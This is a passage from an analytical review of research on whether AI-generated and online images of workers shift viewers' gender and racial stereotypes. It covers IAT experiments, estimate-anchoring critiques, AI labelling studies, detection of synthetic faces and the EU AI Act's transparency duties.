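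Frequent generator users also expressed more sexist views. In Study 2, the correlations between use and three measures of explicit bias and sexism ranged from .13 to .21, so generator use accounted for roughly 2–5% of the differences between people. Sim and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to stereotyped pictures might have long-term effects, but acknowledge that they found only a correlation. The same correlation would also arise if people with sexist views were more drawn to these tools. Men scored higher than women on the same measures in Study 1, so if men also use generators more, gender could explain part of the correlation.

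### Is there room for the bias to grow?

Sim and colleagues propose that stereotyped images had no effect because the bias was already strong and the exposure was brief. If so, more images or repeated sessions might still increase the bias.

Brief exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the counter-stereotypical group saw just as many pictures and its scores fell in Study 1. The explanation works only if the bias is also harder to raise than to lower, perhaps because it is near its upper limit.

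An average D score of .20 is not near any limit. If scores in the baseline group followed a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of .34, about 28% of participants would have scored zero or below. Some of those low scores would be noise, since the IAT measures individuals imprecisely, but the average is still low on the scale. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact*, the control group's implicit bias scores averaged 0.44 among younger participants and 0.51 among older ones. In *The numerology of gender*, participants associated even numbers with femininity at an average D score of .22, which by this measure is about as strong as the link between men and brilliance.

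Research on other stereotypes tests this view more directly. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. They used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures that no study has tested against each other if studies have tested both against the same third procedure. They included only associations that people already held, so if existing biases had little room to grow, attempts to strengthen them should have failed.

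People's existing associations can get stronger, though they may be somewhat easier to weaken. Procedures that directly reinforced an association raised implicit bias by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and procedures that directly contradicted one lowered it by 0.23. For indirect procedures, which work through a related idea, the figures were 0.14 for strengthening and 0.23 for weakening. Sim and colleagues' pictures arguably belong with the indirect procedures, because they show jobs while the test is about brilliance.

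These averages are probably too high, because Forscher and colleagues found signs that studies with nonsignificant results were missing from the literature. The effects also varied widely between studies, so it is not surprising that stereotyped images had no effect in one experiment. In *Are gender-science stereotypes barriers for women in science, technology, engineering, and mathematics?*, reactivating the stereotype that science is for men also had no significant effect on a gender–science IAT.

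A better test of the "already biased" explanation would compare people who start with strong stereotypes to people who start with weak ones. Sim and colleagues couldn't do this because they measured bias only after the pictures. But taking an IAT beforehand can itself change how people behave. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a hiring experiment in which bias was 13% lower when participants took an IAT first.

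### Pictures of jobs and a test of brilliance

A simpler possible reason for the null result is that the test didn't measure what viewers learned from the pictures. A picture of a male physicist would raise the D score only if the viewer linked the man with physics, physics with genius, and so men with genius. The link with genius is even weaker for an architect or a software developer.

According to *On the gender–science stereotypes held by scientists*, scientists' explicit (stated) gender stereotypes matched gender ratios, while their implicit (automatic) ones matched their scientific identity. If the same is true of people in general, a viewer who learned from pictures how many women do a job would be more likely to show it in a stated estimate than on an Implicit Association Test.

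The brilliance stereotype shows a similar split between timed tests and direct questions. *Men more likely than women to be seen as brilliant* (2020) reports the research that introduced this IAT. Participants linked brilliance with men on the timed test but disagreed with the stereotype when asked, and in one of the studies they said that being "super smart" was more typical of women. Sim and colleagues' participants said that genius was slightly more typical of men, so the two kinds of measure differed less in their sample.

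The same problem affects the positive result in Study 1. People can partly control how they respond, so a lower D score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker association. Forscher and colleagues found that giving people the goal of showing less bias lowered IAT scores by 0.38 standard deviations, a larger drop than directly contradicting the association produced. Someone who sees female engineers and male receptionists in every set of pictures may guess that the study is about sexism and try to appear unbiased. Balanced pictures give less of a hint, which would fit with their having no effect. But this doesn't explain Study 3, where the pictures were just as obvious and scores didn't fall.

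### Why Study 3 found nothing

Sim and colleagues are unsure why the effect disappeared. They ran Study 3 in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, when the news was full of stories about diversity programmes and AI. They suggest that people who felt exhausted or overwhelmed might have tuned out images that challenged stereotypes.

This explanation is a guess, because the researchers report no measure of how closely participants followed the news or how tired of it they were, and many other things may have changed between the studies. Some of their data also count against it. They excluded 1.5% of the people who completed Study 3, compared with 4.5% in Study 1, and one reason for exclusion was failing attention checks on the IAT, so participants in Study 3 don't appear to have been less attentive. The pictures also seem to have affected some of them, since women who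 had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical images were more likely to say that generators should show equal numbers of women and men.

Chance is at least as good an explanation as the political one. Researchers tend to follow up results that stand out, and in small studies those results are often overestimates. Still, if all three studies measured the same effect, results at least this far apart would occur only about 5% of the time, so there may be a real difference between the studies that nobody has identified. Repeating the experiment in a quieter period, with enough participants to detect an effect of 0.1, would be a fair test of the political explanation.

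### Does a lower IAT score change anything?

Counter-stereotypical images may lower implicit bias a little, but this reduction matters most if it changes how people treat others. Forscher and colleagues found little sign that it does.

Procedures that directly contradicted an association changed behaviour by only 0.10 standard deviations. Across all procedures, the researchers found no evidence that changes in implicit bias led to changes in behaviour or explicit beliefs. This part of the analysis used far fewer studies, with 63 samples for behaviour. More than 80% of the samples in the whole meta-analysis consisted entirely of university students, and only 38, under 7%, included a later follow-up. In the University of Arkansas' *Research Examines Link Between Unconscious Bias and Its Effect on Behavior*, Forscher contrasts this with a common assumption that the effects of bias training last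 a long time.

Calvin Lai, the joint first author, argues that attitudes and beliefs will shift if people come across counter-stereotypical examples so often that those examples become typical (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2019). A single session with 48 pictures can't test this claim, which is about a changed environment.

Researchers have also long disputed how well the IAT predicts behaviour. Forscher and colleagues list five earlier meta-analyses of the correlation between implicit measures and behaviour, with averages of .10, .14, .15, .27 and .28. At these averages, a person's score accounts for between 1% and about 8% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation depends partly on the topic and tends to be lowest on sensitive subjects such as race, where people may act against their automatic associations.

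Researchers interpret this evidence very differently. *The acquisition of the gender‐brilliance stereotype*, which used a version of the brilliance test, says the evidence shows that the IAT has strong predictive validity as a measure of stereotypes. But the editorial *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test* concludes that the test predicts behaviour weakly and adds almost nothing to what people report about themselves. It also cites research showing that IAT scores reflect other things besides associations, such as how well people can override a biased response.

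Sim and colleagues side with defenders of implicit bias tests, citing findings that implicit bias correlates with behaviour across regions and cultures as well as among individuals. Averaging over many people cancels out much of the noise in individual scores, so a test can be informative about a region even if it is a poor guide to any one resident. But regions with more biased scores also differ in wages, schooling and politics, any of which could explain the correlation.

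Sceptics have a stronger case when they doubt that changing people's IAT scores changes their behaviour, which is the question that matters for image generators. If the scores have little to do with what people do, then it is not very reassuring that stereotyped images fail to raise them, and a small drop after counter-stereotypical images is not much of a benefit.

### When stereotyped advice does have an effect

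Allan and colleagues got a clearly different result from Sim and colleagues. In all four of the first-impression experiments described earlier, stereotypical advice strengthened the gender bias that people already had.

Advice that was only half stereotypical still biased people. In the first experiment, some participants got one stereotypical trait and one neutral trait for each face instead of two stereotypical ones. Their bias was 38% as large as the bias in the advice, about the same as the 37% for participants who got two stereotypical traits.

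Participants accepted suggestions of male-typical traits for women's faces as readily as female-typical ones, but they resisted suggestions of female-typical traits for men's faces more than male-typical ones. Allan and colleagues suggest that decades of equality campaigns have challenged stereotypes about women but largely not those about men. If pictures work the same way, male nurses would meet more resistance than female physicists, but Sim and colleagues always showed the two together.

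This gap was smaller when GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of the people than when the system only highlighted traits. In the third experiment, participants' bias was 51% as large as the bias in stereotypical descriptions and 45% as large, in the opposite direction, as the bias in counter-stereotypical ones. In the fourth, the figures were 51% and 40%. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in either experiment.

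Neutral advice removed any detectable bias in the third experiment, where the researchers pushed GPT-3.5 to use the neutral traits word for word. In the fourth, where the model could phrase the descriptions freely, participants chose the neutral traits less often and some bias remained. So neutral material can reduce bias, at least when people use it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Allan and colleagues gave people advice on the same judgment that the study measured, so people could copy it. Sim and colleagues showed people pictures of jobs and then gave them a timed test about brilliance, so they had nothing to copy and any impression from the pictures had to carry over to a different task. AI-generated stereotypes therefore have a clear effect when people use them as advice on a decision, and a much less certain one when people just see them and then do something else, which is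 closer to how people encounter most pictures in a social feed.

### What people want generators to show

Even if counter-stereotypical pictures reduce bias, few people want them. In Study 3, Sim and colleagues asked participants to choose a policy for how image generators should depict women and men at work:

| Preferred policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Match the real workforce | 44% |
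| Show equal numbers | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Show more women than men, if it helps reduce inequality | 4% |
| Exaggerate real differences | 1.3% |

The 4% figure may understate support for images that reverse stereotypes. The option described showing more women than men across professions. The pictures in the experiments reversed the stereotype in both directions, including men as nurses and receptionists, and respondents had no option to choose that.

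Women in the baseline group most often wanted generators to match the real workforce, but women who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures most often wanted equal numbers of men and women. Men mostly preferred a match with the workforce whatever they had seen. Sim and colleagues suggest that women may be more open to changes that favour their own group and that men may see these changes as a threat to their status, but they didn't test either explanation.

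The least popular policy is the closest to what Stable Diffusion XL did with software developers. None of the three studies tested the most popular policy, which was to show women and men in their real proportions. Participants saw pictures that were stereotypical, balanced or reversed.

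## Whether images change estimates of who holds a job, and whether an AI label matters

Sim and colleagues showed people pictures of workers but didn't ask them to estimate how many women or men do those jobs. AlDahoul and colleagues did, and participants' estimates changed after only six pictures. The two views differ on what such a change means. On the learning view, someone who sees six male accountants and then gives a higher estimate of the share of accountants who are men has learned something, even if it is wrong. A sceptic can answer that this person's beliefs about accountants haven't changed, and that they gave a higher number because the six men were fresh in their mind.

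### Six pictures and one question

The researchers recruited US residents with English as their first language through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. They preregistered the work, filing their plan before collecting data. In each of four experiments, participants looked at six AI-generated pictures, answered a few questions about each one, and then gave a percentage.

| Subject of the pictures | Non-inclusive set | Inclusive set | Final question |
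|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | Six White people | One person from each of six racial groups | What percentage of chefs (or dietitians, or journalists) in the US are White? |
| Accountants, mathematicians or tailors | Six men | Three men and three women | What percentage of accountants (or mathematicians, or tailors) in the US are men? |
| Middle Eastern men | Six men with beards | Men with varying amounts of facial hair | What is your estimation of the percentage of Middle Eastern men who have beards? |
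| Middle Eastern women | Six women with head covers | Three women with head covers and three without | What is your estimation of the percentage of Middle Eastern women who wear headcovers? |

The researchers made the non-inclusive pictures with the unmodified Stable Diffusion XL and the inclusive ones with retrained versions of it. Each experiment had four groups, because participants saw either inclusive or non-inclusive pictures and read that either AI or an artist had made them. Another 135 people answered each final question without seeing any pictures.

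In the two job experiments, the sets differed only in the attribute the question was about. In the experiment on White workers, both sets had three men and three women, and in the experiment on men, both sets had one person from each racial group.

The all-male sets are close to what the generator produces. By the team's counts, women appear in 9.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of accountants, 4.3% of mathematicians and 0.6% of tailors, so a set of six pictures would be all male about 56%, 77% and 97% of the time. The all-White sets are less typical. About 61% of the generator's chefs are White, so a set of six would be all White about 5% of the time. Also, half of the chefs in the experiment were women, but women make up just 0.2% of the chefs the generator produces.

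Compared with seeing no pictures, seeing the inclusive pictures lowered people's estimates on all four questions. Seeing the non-inclusive pictures raised estimates on three questions but had no significant effect on the fourth, which asked how many workers are White.

AlDahoul and colleagues call a lower estimate less biased, but they don't compare the answers with the actual workforce. The experiments therefore show whether the answers rose or fell, but not whether they became more accurate. Someone who started with the right figure could guess too low after seeing an inclusive set of images.

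Their preprint plots the answers and gives significance levels, but not averages or Cohen's d. The significance levels still allow a rough lower limit on d for the question about men, where both sets of pictures moved estimates away from those of the no-picture group with p < .0001. If every group had 135 people, the sample size the researchers calculated they would need, that result requires a d of at least about 0.48. This is similar to the 0.46 in Glickman and Sharot's financial-manager experiment, where participants saw 300 pictures instead of six.

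The exception for White workers may come from people's starting estimates. Suppose someone thinks that 80% of journalists are White, and the learning view's updating formula gives that belief a starting weight of 20 remembered cases. Seeing six White journalists would raise the estimate only to 85%, while seeing an inclusive set with one White journalist would lower it to 65%. A 5-point shift is much harder to detect than a 15-point shift.

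### A new answer or a new belief?

Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the pictures almost certainly caused the differences in the answers, but it is less certain that anyone's beliefs changed.

People who are unsure of a number tend to drift towards one they have just had in mind, even if it is irrelevant, which psychologists call anchoring. AlDahoul and colleagues' participants recorded the perceived gender and race of the person in each picture before giving a percentage. Someone in an all-male group therefore had to enter "male" six times before the question about men, which made 100% an obvious starting point. Similarly, in the experiments on Middle Eastern people, participants described each man's facial hair before estimating how many such men have beards, and each woman's head cover before estimating how many such women wear one.

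Participants may also have guessed what the study was about. Being asked for the percentage of men after 18 questions about age, gender and race makes the topic obvious, and some people try to give the answer they think the researchers want. Others may have reasonably assumed that they were shown six accountants for a reason, and taken the pictures as a hint.

The people who saw no pictures can't be used to rule out anchoring, because they answered only the final question. Comparing the inclusive and non-inclusive groups is fairer, since both did the same task. But anchoring would produce a difference there too, because people who saw three men out of six would start from 50% and people who saw six out of six would start from 100%. It would also produce the exception for White workers, because someone who already thinks 80% of workers are White has little room to move towards 100%.

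A better experiment would vary the pictures and the task separately. Half the participants would record each person's gender, as before, and the other half would answer an unrelated question, such as whether the scene is indoors. If all-male pictures raised the estimates equally in both groups, recording gender could not be the cause.

An additional group would see the same six men and record their gender, but would read that the men were hotel guests. Participants would then estimate the share of accountants who are men. Six hotel guests are no evidence about accountants, so a shift in this group's estimates would suggest anchoring. To discourage participants from answering just to please the researchers, the percentage question could appear in what looks like a separate survey, with a bonus for accuracy.

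Suppose the gap between all-male and mixed pictures is 0.5 standard deviations when people record gender and 0.25 when they don't. The experiment would then need about 500 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

Until someone runs that test, the safest interpretation is that the pictures changed the answers people gave a minute later. Anchoring probably accounts for some of the change, because the task leads so directly into the question, but we can't tell from the existing data how much.

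### Why estimates moved and implicit bias didn't

If six pictures can change an estimate, it is odd that 48 pictures left Sim and colleagues' participants no more biased than before. The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Stereotypical pictures seen | Comparison group | What people did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlDahoul and colleagues | 6, of one profession | Saw no pictures | Estimated the share of men in that profession | Higher estimates |
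| Glickman and Sharot | 300, of one profession | Saw fractals | Chose the likeliest financial manager from six faces | More choices of White men |
| Sim and colleagues, Study 1 | 48, of twelve occupations | Used the same tool to see objects and animals | Sorted words about gender and brilliance against the clock | No detectable increase in bias |

The difference between explicit beliefs and implicit bias can't be the whole explanation, because Sim and colleagues' pictures didn't change people's explicit beliefs about genius either.

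A difference in how closely the questions matched the pictures fits the results better. AlDahoul and colleagues showed people pictures of accountants and asked about accountants, while Sim and colleagues showed people pictures of jobs and tested them on brilliance. Sim and colleagues' groups were probably large enough to reveal an effect of 0.48, so if participants formed a new impression of who does these jobs, most of it didn't carry over to brilliance.

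The comparison groups matter less than they might seem. As with Glickman and Sharot's fractals, merely seeing the profession could explain why the all-male pictures raised the estimates, but not why the mixed pictures lowered them, since the people who saw the mixed pictures also looked at six accountants and answered the same questions about each one.

When a question is close to what the pictures show, people can answer it by repeating what they have just seen. A small addition to Sim and colleagues' design would fill the gap this leaves between the two sets of experiments. Their participants judged whether pictures looked like real photographs and never had to record anyone's gender. If researchers then asked them what percentage of physicists, nurses and architects are women, a shift in the expected direction for each job would be hard to explain by anchoring on a single number.

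### Does it matter if viewers know that AI made the picture?

People who read that the images came from AI gave about the same answers as people who read that they came from an artist, on all four questions and for both kinds of picture. AlDahoul and colleagues overstate this result when they conclude that the effect comes entirely from what the images show, whatever their source.

Their data make a large label effect unlikely. None of the eight comparisons between the labels was statistically significant. With 135 people per group, all eight comparisons would miss a consistent effect of 0.2 standard deviations only about 2% of the time. They would miss an effect of 0.1 about a third of the time, so a small effect remains quite possible.

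The choice of labels is a bigger limitation, because no group believed it was looking at photographs of real accountants, which is what someone on a social network is likely to assume when a realistic picture has no label. An artist's picture of an accountant is no better evidence about the workforce than an AI system's, so a careful viewer would discount both. The experiment therefore can't show whether an AI label makes people discount a picture they would otherwise take for a photograph.

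People may also react to the label in opposite ways. Some trust a picture less once they know AI made it, while others may give it more weight, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did with answers they believed came from an AI. If the two reactions were about equally common, the label would hardly change the average estimate. Anchoring would produce the same null result, since an irrelevant number can sway an estimate regardless of its source.

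Most other research on AI labels concerns news and misinformation. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews several of these experiments, in which labels often changed what people believed or whom they trusted. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post.

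Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that came with them, but more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. The labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI-generated images. Similarly, viewers who learn to distrust labelled pictures of jobs may put more trust in an unlabelled stock photo that is just as skewed.

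Labels can also affect the reputation of whoever posts the picture. Li and Lu found that news organisations lost trust when they used generated images instead of photographs, but lost less if they explained that they did so to protect someone's privacy. Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. One creator LeeYouk interviewed worried that viewers would scroll past a post with an AI label. If many creators feel the same way, they have a reason not to disclose.

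LeeYouk then built a prototype feed that shows where, how and why a creator used AI. In a test, 15 viewers each assessed nine posts about the US-Iran conflict. They used the extra information, but thinking well of a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed. Fifteen people are too few to estimate the size of any effect.

These results don't contradict AlDahoul and colleagues' null result, because the labels had to correct different kinds of error. Viewers who see an AI label on a fake photograph of an explosion learn that the event may not have happened. A picture of a male accountant isn't false in itself, since many accountants are men, and viewers can't learn from the word "AI" that the generator shows men nine times out of ten. A label giving that figure would be more relevant. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, described earlier, people sometimes picked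 up less of a system's bias after a general warning about AI errors, so a specific warning about who is missing from the pictures seems worth testing.

### Recognising AI images without a label

Viewers can't apply what they know about image generators if they don't realise an image is AI-generated. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, used an online game to test whether people can tell. The 165 participants completed 233 sessions, each time sorting 20 pictures of men and women into real and AI-generated. They were right 53.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 51.8% of the AI images and took the rest for real photographs.

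Pavão made the test hard on purpose. Pavão generated the AI images in Midjourney v7, using captions of real photographs as prompts, then ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The 54% figure therefore applies to images selected for realism, not to AI images in general. Pavão argues that this selection reflects actual practice, because people who post AI portraits also pick the best of several attempts. The players came largely through personal and professional networks and probably knew more about AI than most people.

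Some pictures were much easier than others, as accuracy on single images ranged from 26% to 87%. Some players also seem to have been better than others. Session scores had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with the roughly 11 expected if everyone had guessed.

Taking more time helped, and quick answers were close to chance. Players spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each picture. People scrolling on a phone give each image much less time, and they usually have no reason to wonder whether it is real.

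People may be worst at recognizing AI-generated faces as fake when the faces are of the kind that generators overproduce. In the first experiment of *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), 124 adults judged White AI-generated faces to be human more often than real human faces. The participants who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. The paper links the effect to training data in which White faces are overrepresented. The AI-generated faces in the study came from older generators, so the result may not hold for current ones.

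Poor recognition of AI images matters for stereotypes only if knowing the source would change what viewers conclude. If AlDahoul and colleagues are right that it wouldn't, being able to spot AI images doesn't protect people from the effect. Otherwise, viewers need a visible label, because few will recognize the images on their own.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed two duties that affect AI-generated images. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. People and organisations that use AI professionally to make a "deep fake" must tell viewers it is AI-generated, with a label that anyone can notice without special tools.

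The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "deep fake" to cover realistic pictures of people who could plausibly exist, as well as imitations of real individuals, if the result would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A web agency that posts a photorealistic AI picture of a software developer on its business page would therefore probably have to label it. A cartoon of a developer would probably not need a label, and neither would a picture that someone posts from a private account for personal, non-professional reasons.

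Social networks that only carry other people's images have no labelling duty under the Act, although the European Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. Viewers may therefore see no label even where the law required a mark in the file. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Generators that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set this grace period, which never applied to the visible labels. Both duties now apply to old and new systems. Fines for breaking the rules can reach up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

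The label must disclose that AI generated or altered the picture, but it doesn't have to indicate how typical the people in it are of their profession. The duties aren't retroactive, so deep fakes from before 2 August 2026 can stay online without a label.

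## Whether the effect lasts and reaches decisions

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes of showing them pictures. A shift in belief that fades within the hour does little harm unless people keep seeing similar pictures. Even a lasting change in someone's guess about who accountants are matters less if it never affects how they treat accountants or people who want to become accountants.

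Suppose a day of scrolling raises a viewer's estimate of the share of developers who are men by 1 percentage point, and a fraction f of that shift survives until the next day. If every day is the same, the total shift settles at:

1 + f + f² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f) points

If 90% of each day's shift survives, the viewer ends up 10 points too high. If only 10% survives, the viewer stays about 1.1 points too high and loses most of that within a day after the pictures stop. The formula is too simple, because it assumes that each day's pictures have the same effect whatever the viewer already believes, but it shows how much the result depends on f.

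The best evidence on whether the effect lasts and influences decisions comes from studies of ordinary online images, mainly Google search results. Researchers have done very little of this work with AI-generated images.

### What carries over to synthetic images

If photographs of male engineers change what people think, convincing synthetic pictures probably do too, because they show viewers the same thing. Players of Pavão's game could barely tell synthetic pictures from photographs, and AlDahoul and colleagues found no sign that an AI label changed people's estimates.

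The size of the effect is less likely to carry over, because some generators exaggerate far more than Google does. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared Google Images with US workforce data for 685 occupations. On average, men made up about 57.5% of the people in the pictures and 54% of those in the jobs. The gap was much larger for Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of software developers, which showed hardly any women. On the learning view, more extreme pictures should have a larger effect.

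The way people come across the pictures could instead weaken the effect. Someone who searches for "astronaut" wants to know what astronauts look like and may treat the results as an answer. An AI-generated astronaut in an advert doesn't answer a question the viewer had, so it may influence the viewer less.

The effect of synthetic images also depends on what they replace. A web agency that couldn't generate a picture of a developer would probably buy a stock photo, which might also show a young man. Synthetic images make viewers more biased than they would otherwise be only if they are more skewed than the pictures they replace, or if they increase the number of skewed pictures people see.

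### Searching for pictures instead of text

Guilbeault and colleagues' 2024 study has two parts. In the first, the researchers collected Google images for 3,495 social categories, such as "banker" and "neighbour", and paid people to label the gender of the faces. Including images from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, they had more than a million images. They collected the Google images in August 2020, before text-to-image generators were in wide use. Of the categories they could compare across images and text, 62% leaned male in Google Images and 56% in Google News articles.

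The second part was an experiment that 423 US adults completed in March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations in science, technology and the arts, and uploaded a picture for each. Another searched Google News for the same occupations and uploaded written descriptions. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants in all groups rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

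The main outcome was how far ratings were from zero in either direction. They were 0.06 further from zero in the image group than in the other two groups, which were almost identical. Participants weren't asked to estimate the share of workers who are men, but if the scale is read that way, 0.06 is a difference of 3 percentage points, such as 68% men instead of 65%. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

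The pictures people uploaded were also far more gendered than the texts, by 0.42 on a similar scale, because a paragraph about a geneticist often doesn't mention gender. The difference in people's ratings was about a seventh as large.

This experiment compares images with text, not biased images with unbiased ones. No participant saw a balanced page of search results, so the experiment can't show how much a fairer search engine would help. Guilbeault and colleagues also compared people who uploaded a picture showing a gender with people who uploaded text stating one. The picture group gave stronger ratings (0.41 against 0.35), which suggests that a picture conveys gender more forcefully than a pronoun does. But participants chose what to upload, so the pictures and text may have differed in other ways.

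The ratings also came straight after each upload so, as with AlDahoul and colleagues' percentages, people may have repeated what they had just seen.

After all 22 occupations, participants took an IAT that measures how strongly people link men with science and women with the liberal arts. These are the differences in average D scores:

| Comparison | Difference in D score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
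| Image group minus control group | 0.11 | .005 |
| Text group minus control group | 0.06 | .24 |
| Image group minus text group | 0.05 | .09 |

Searching for pictures of jobs raised implicit bias compared with searching for apples and guitars. But the text group showed about half that increase, and the difference between pictures and text could be due to chance.

The increase seems to conflict with Sim and colleagues' null result for stereotyped pictures. A likely reason for the difference is that this test matched the subject of the pictures more closely. Participants looked up astrophysicists and poets, then sorted words about science and the arts.

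Participants took the IAT again three days later, and only the image group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues interpret this as an enduring effect. This result is the best evidence that online pictures of jobs can affect people for days, but it is weak. The main article doesn't report how large the remaining difference was. Finding a significant result for images and a nonsignificant one for text also doesn't establish that the effect of images lasted longer. The researchers call their IAT results suggestive because the scores were less stable across their two preregistered studies than people's stated ratings were.

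### How quickly changes in implicit bias fade

An effect on the IAT that lasts three days would be unusual. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (2016), Lai, Skinner and colleagues tested nine ways of lowering implicit racial bias on more than 6,300 students. Their IAT measured whether people link White faces with good words and Black faces with bad ones. Students took it right after the intervention and again in a second session, on average about two days later in the larger of the two studies and about three days later in the smaller one.

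These are five of the nine results, with both studies combined. The numbers are reductions in bias compared with a control group, in standard deviations:

| Intervention | Straight after | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a vivid story with a White attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Planning to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practising the test with admired Black and notorious White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
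| Seeing Black faces with positive words and White faces with negative ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Learning how to fake the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |

All nine worked at first, and none had a reliable effect by the second session. The effect was no larger among students who came back sooner, so Lai and colleagues conclude that it faded within about a day.

Faking was a sham treatment, included for comparison. The other eight treatments had an average effect of 0.35 immediately afterwards and about 0.06 in the second session, so roughly a sixth of the effect remained, though the true fraction may be zero. With f at one sixth, the formula above implies that daily exposure would build up to only 1.2 times the effect of a single day. If the effects of pictures of workers fade at the same rate, a steady supply of skewed images could still keep people somewhat biased, but most of the bias would disappear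 soon after the supply stopped.

That condition is very uncertain, because Lai and colleagues studied feelings about racial groups, not ideas about who does a job, and they tried to reduce bias rather than increase it. A fact like "most perukers are women" might stay in memory longer than a change in reaction times. Their data can't show whether it does, because the interventions didn't reliably change students' stated racial preferences even at the start.

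Stated answers would be better to retest than IAT scores, because a small lasting change is easier to detect with a more stable measure. In the larger study, students' stated preferences correlated at .86 between the two sessions, compared with about .27 for their IAT scores.

*Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, a reanalysis of the larger study, offers a reason for the fading. Average bias on each campus returned to roughly its earlier level, but individual students' scores did not. One interpretation is that people's surroundings maintain bias, so the effect of a short intervention wears off once they return to the same campus. On this account, permanently changing the pictures around people could have a lasting effect even though a single session doesn't. But measurement noise would produce much the same pattern, since it affects individual IAT scores far more than campus averages.

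Lasting reductions are rare but have been reported. Lai and colleagues counted 22 earlier experiments that followed people beyond one session. Nine found lasting change, seven found none and six had mixed results. *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work* describes a trial in which 91 students either received a "habit-breaking" training or served as controls. The trained students' IAT scores fell and were still lower eight weeks later. According to *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, other researchers have not reproduced that result. The training was also very different from scrolling past a picture, because it taught people several strategies to use in daily life.

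### Beliefs about age, and a claim about hiring

Pictures can distort the ages of women and men in a job as well as its share of men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that the women in them were consistently younger than the men. Among celebrities whose real ages were known, the gap was 6.5 years on IMDb, 5.4 years in Google Images and 3.3 years on Wikipedia. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work.

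The researchers then tested viewers in an experiment much like the 2024 one. In November 2023, 459 US adults searched Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated objects and estimated the average age of people in each occupation. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had uploaded one of a man.

The pictures probably account for less than half of that gap. Participants chose which picture to upload, so someone who already thinks of dancers as young women may have looked for a picture of one. Compared with the control group, estimates were 1.75 years lower after uploading a woman and 0.64 years higher after uploading a man, a total difference of only 2.4 years. Control participants, who hadn't looked up pictures of the jobs, also gave ages 2.15 years lower for jobs they thought of as female. In the analysis that allows for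 this, the pictures widened the gap by 0.84 years, or about ten months.

According to the article's abstract, searching for images also amplifies bias in hiring preferences. The main evidence is a correlation within the control group, whose members gave lower ideal hiring ages for the occupations they associated with women (r = .58). Since they hadn't searched for pictures of the occupations, the correlation shows that ideas about gender and age go together, but not that pictures change whom people would hire.

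### Choosing a peruker

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, tested hiring choices using four jobs that hardly any Americans know: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wigmaker). Participants first said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job. They answered again after seeing a mock page of Google Images results, made of real pictures, in which the researchers had set the share of men. In two of the three experiments, they then saw photographs of a man and a woman and chose which one to hire.

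| Experiment | Pictures | Change in who seems likelier to do the job | Hiring choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3 (130 people) | 90% men | No significant change | Woman chosen about 39% of the time |
| Study 3 | 50% men | Towards women | Woman chosen about 64% of the time |
| Study 4 (137 people) | 90% men | Towards men | Not asked |
| Study 4 | 30% men | Towards women, about three times as far | Not asked |
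| Study 5 (128 people) | 90% or 30% men | Same pattern as Study 4 | Woman chosen about 33 points more often after mostly female pictures |

The article reports an effect of about 25 percentage points, which is large for one page of pictures. It doesn't print the 39% and 64% figures, but they can be calculated from its test statistics, and the gap between them matches the reported effect.

It is harder to tell which pictures changed the hiring choices, because participants made no such choice before seeing them. Their first answers in Study 3 give a rough baseline. Before seeing any pictures, people thought a woman was the likelier worker a little under 40% of the time, close to how often they later hired the woman after seeing mostly men. This suggests that the balanced page led people to hire the woman more often, while the mostly male page changed little. Similarly, in Sim and colleagues'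 first experiment, only pictures that went against the stereotype had an effect. But in Study 4 the mostly male page did strengthen the male default, so stereotyped pictures aren't always harmless.

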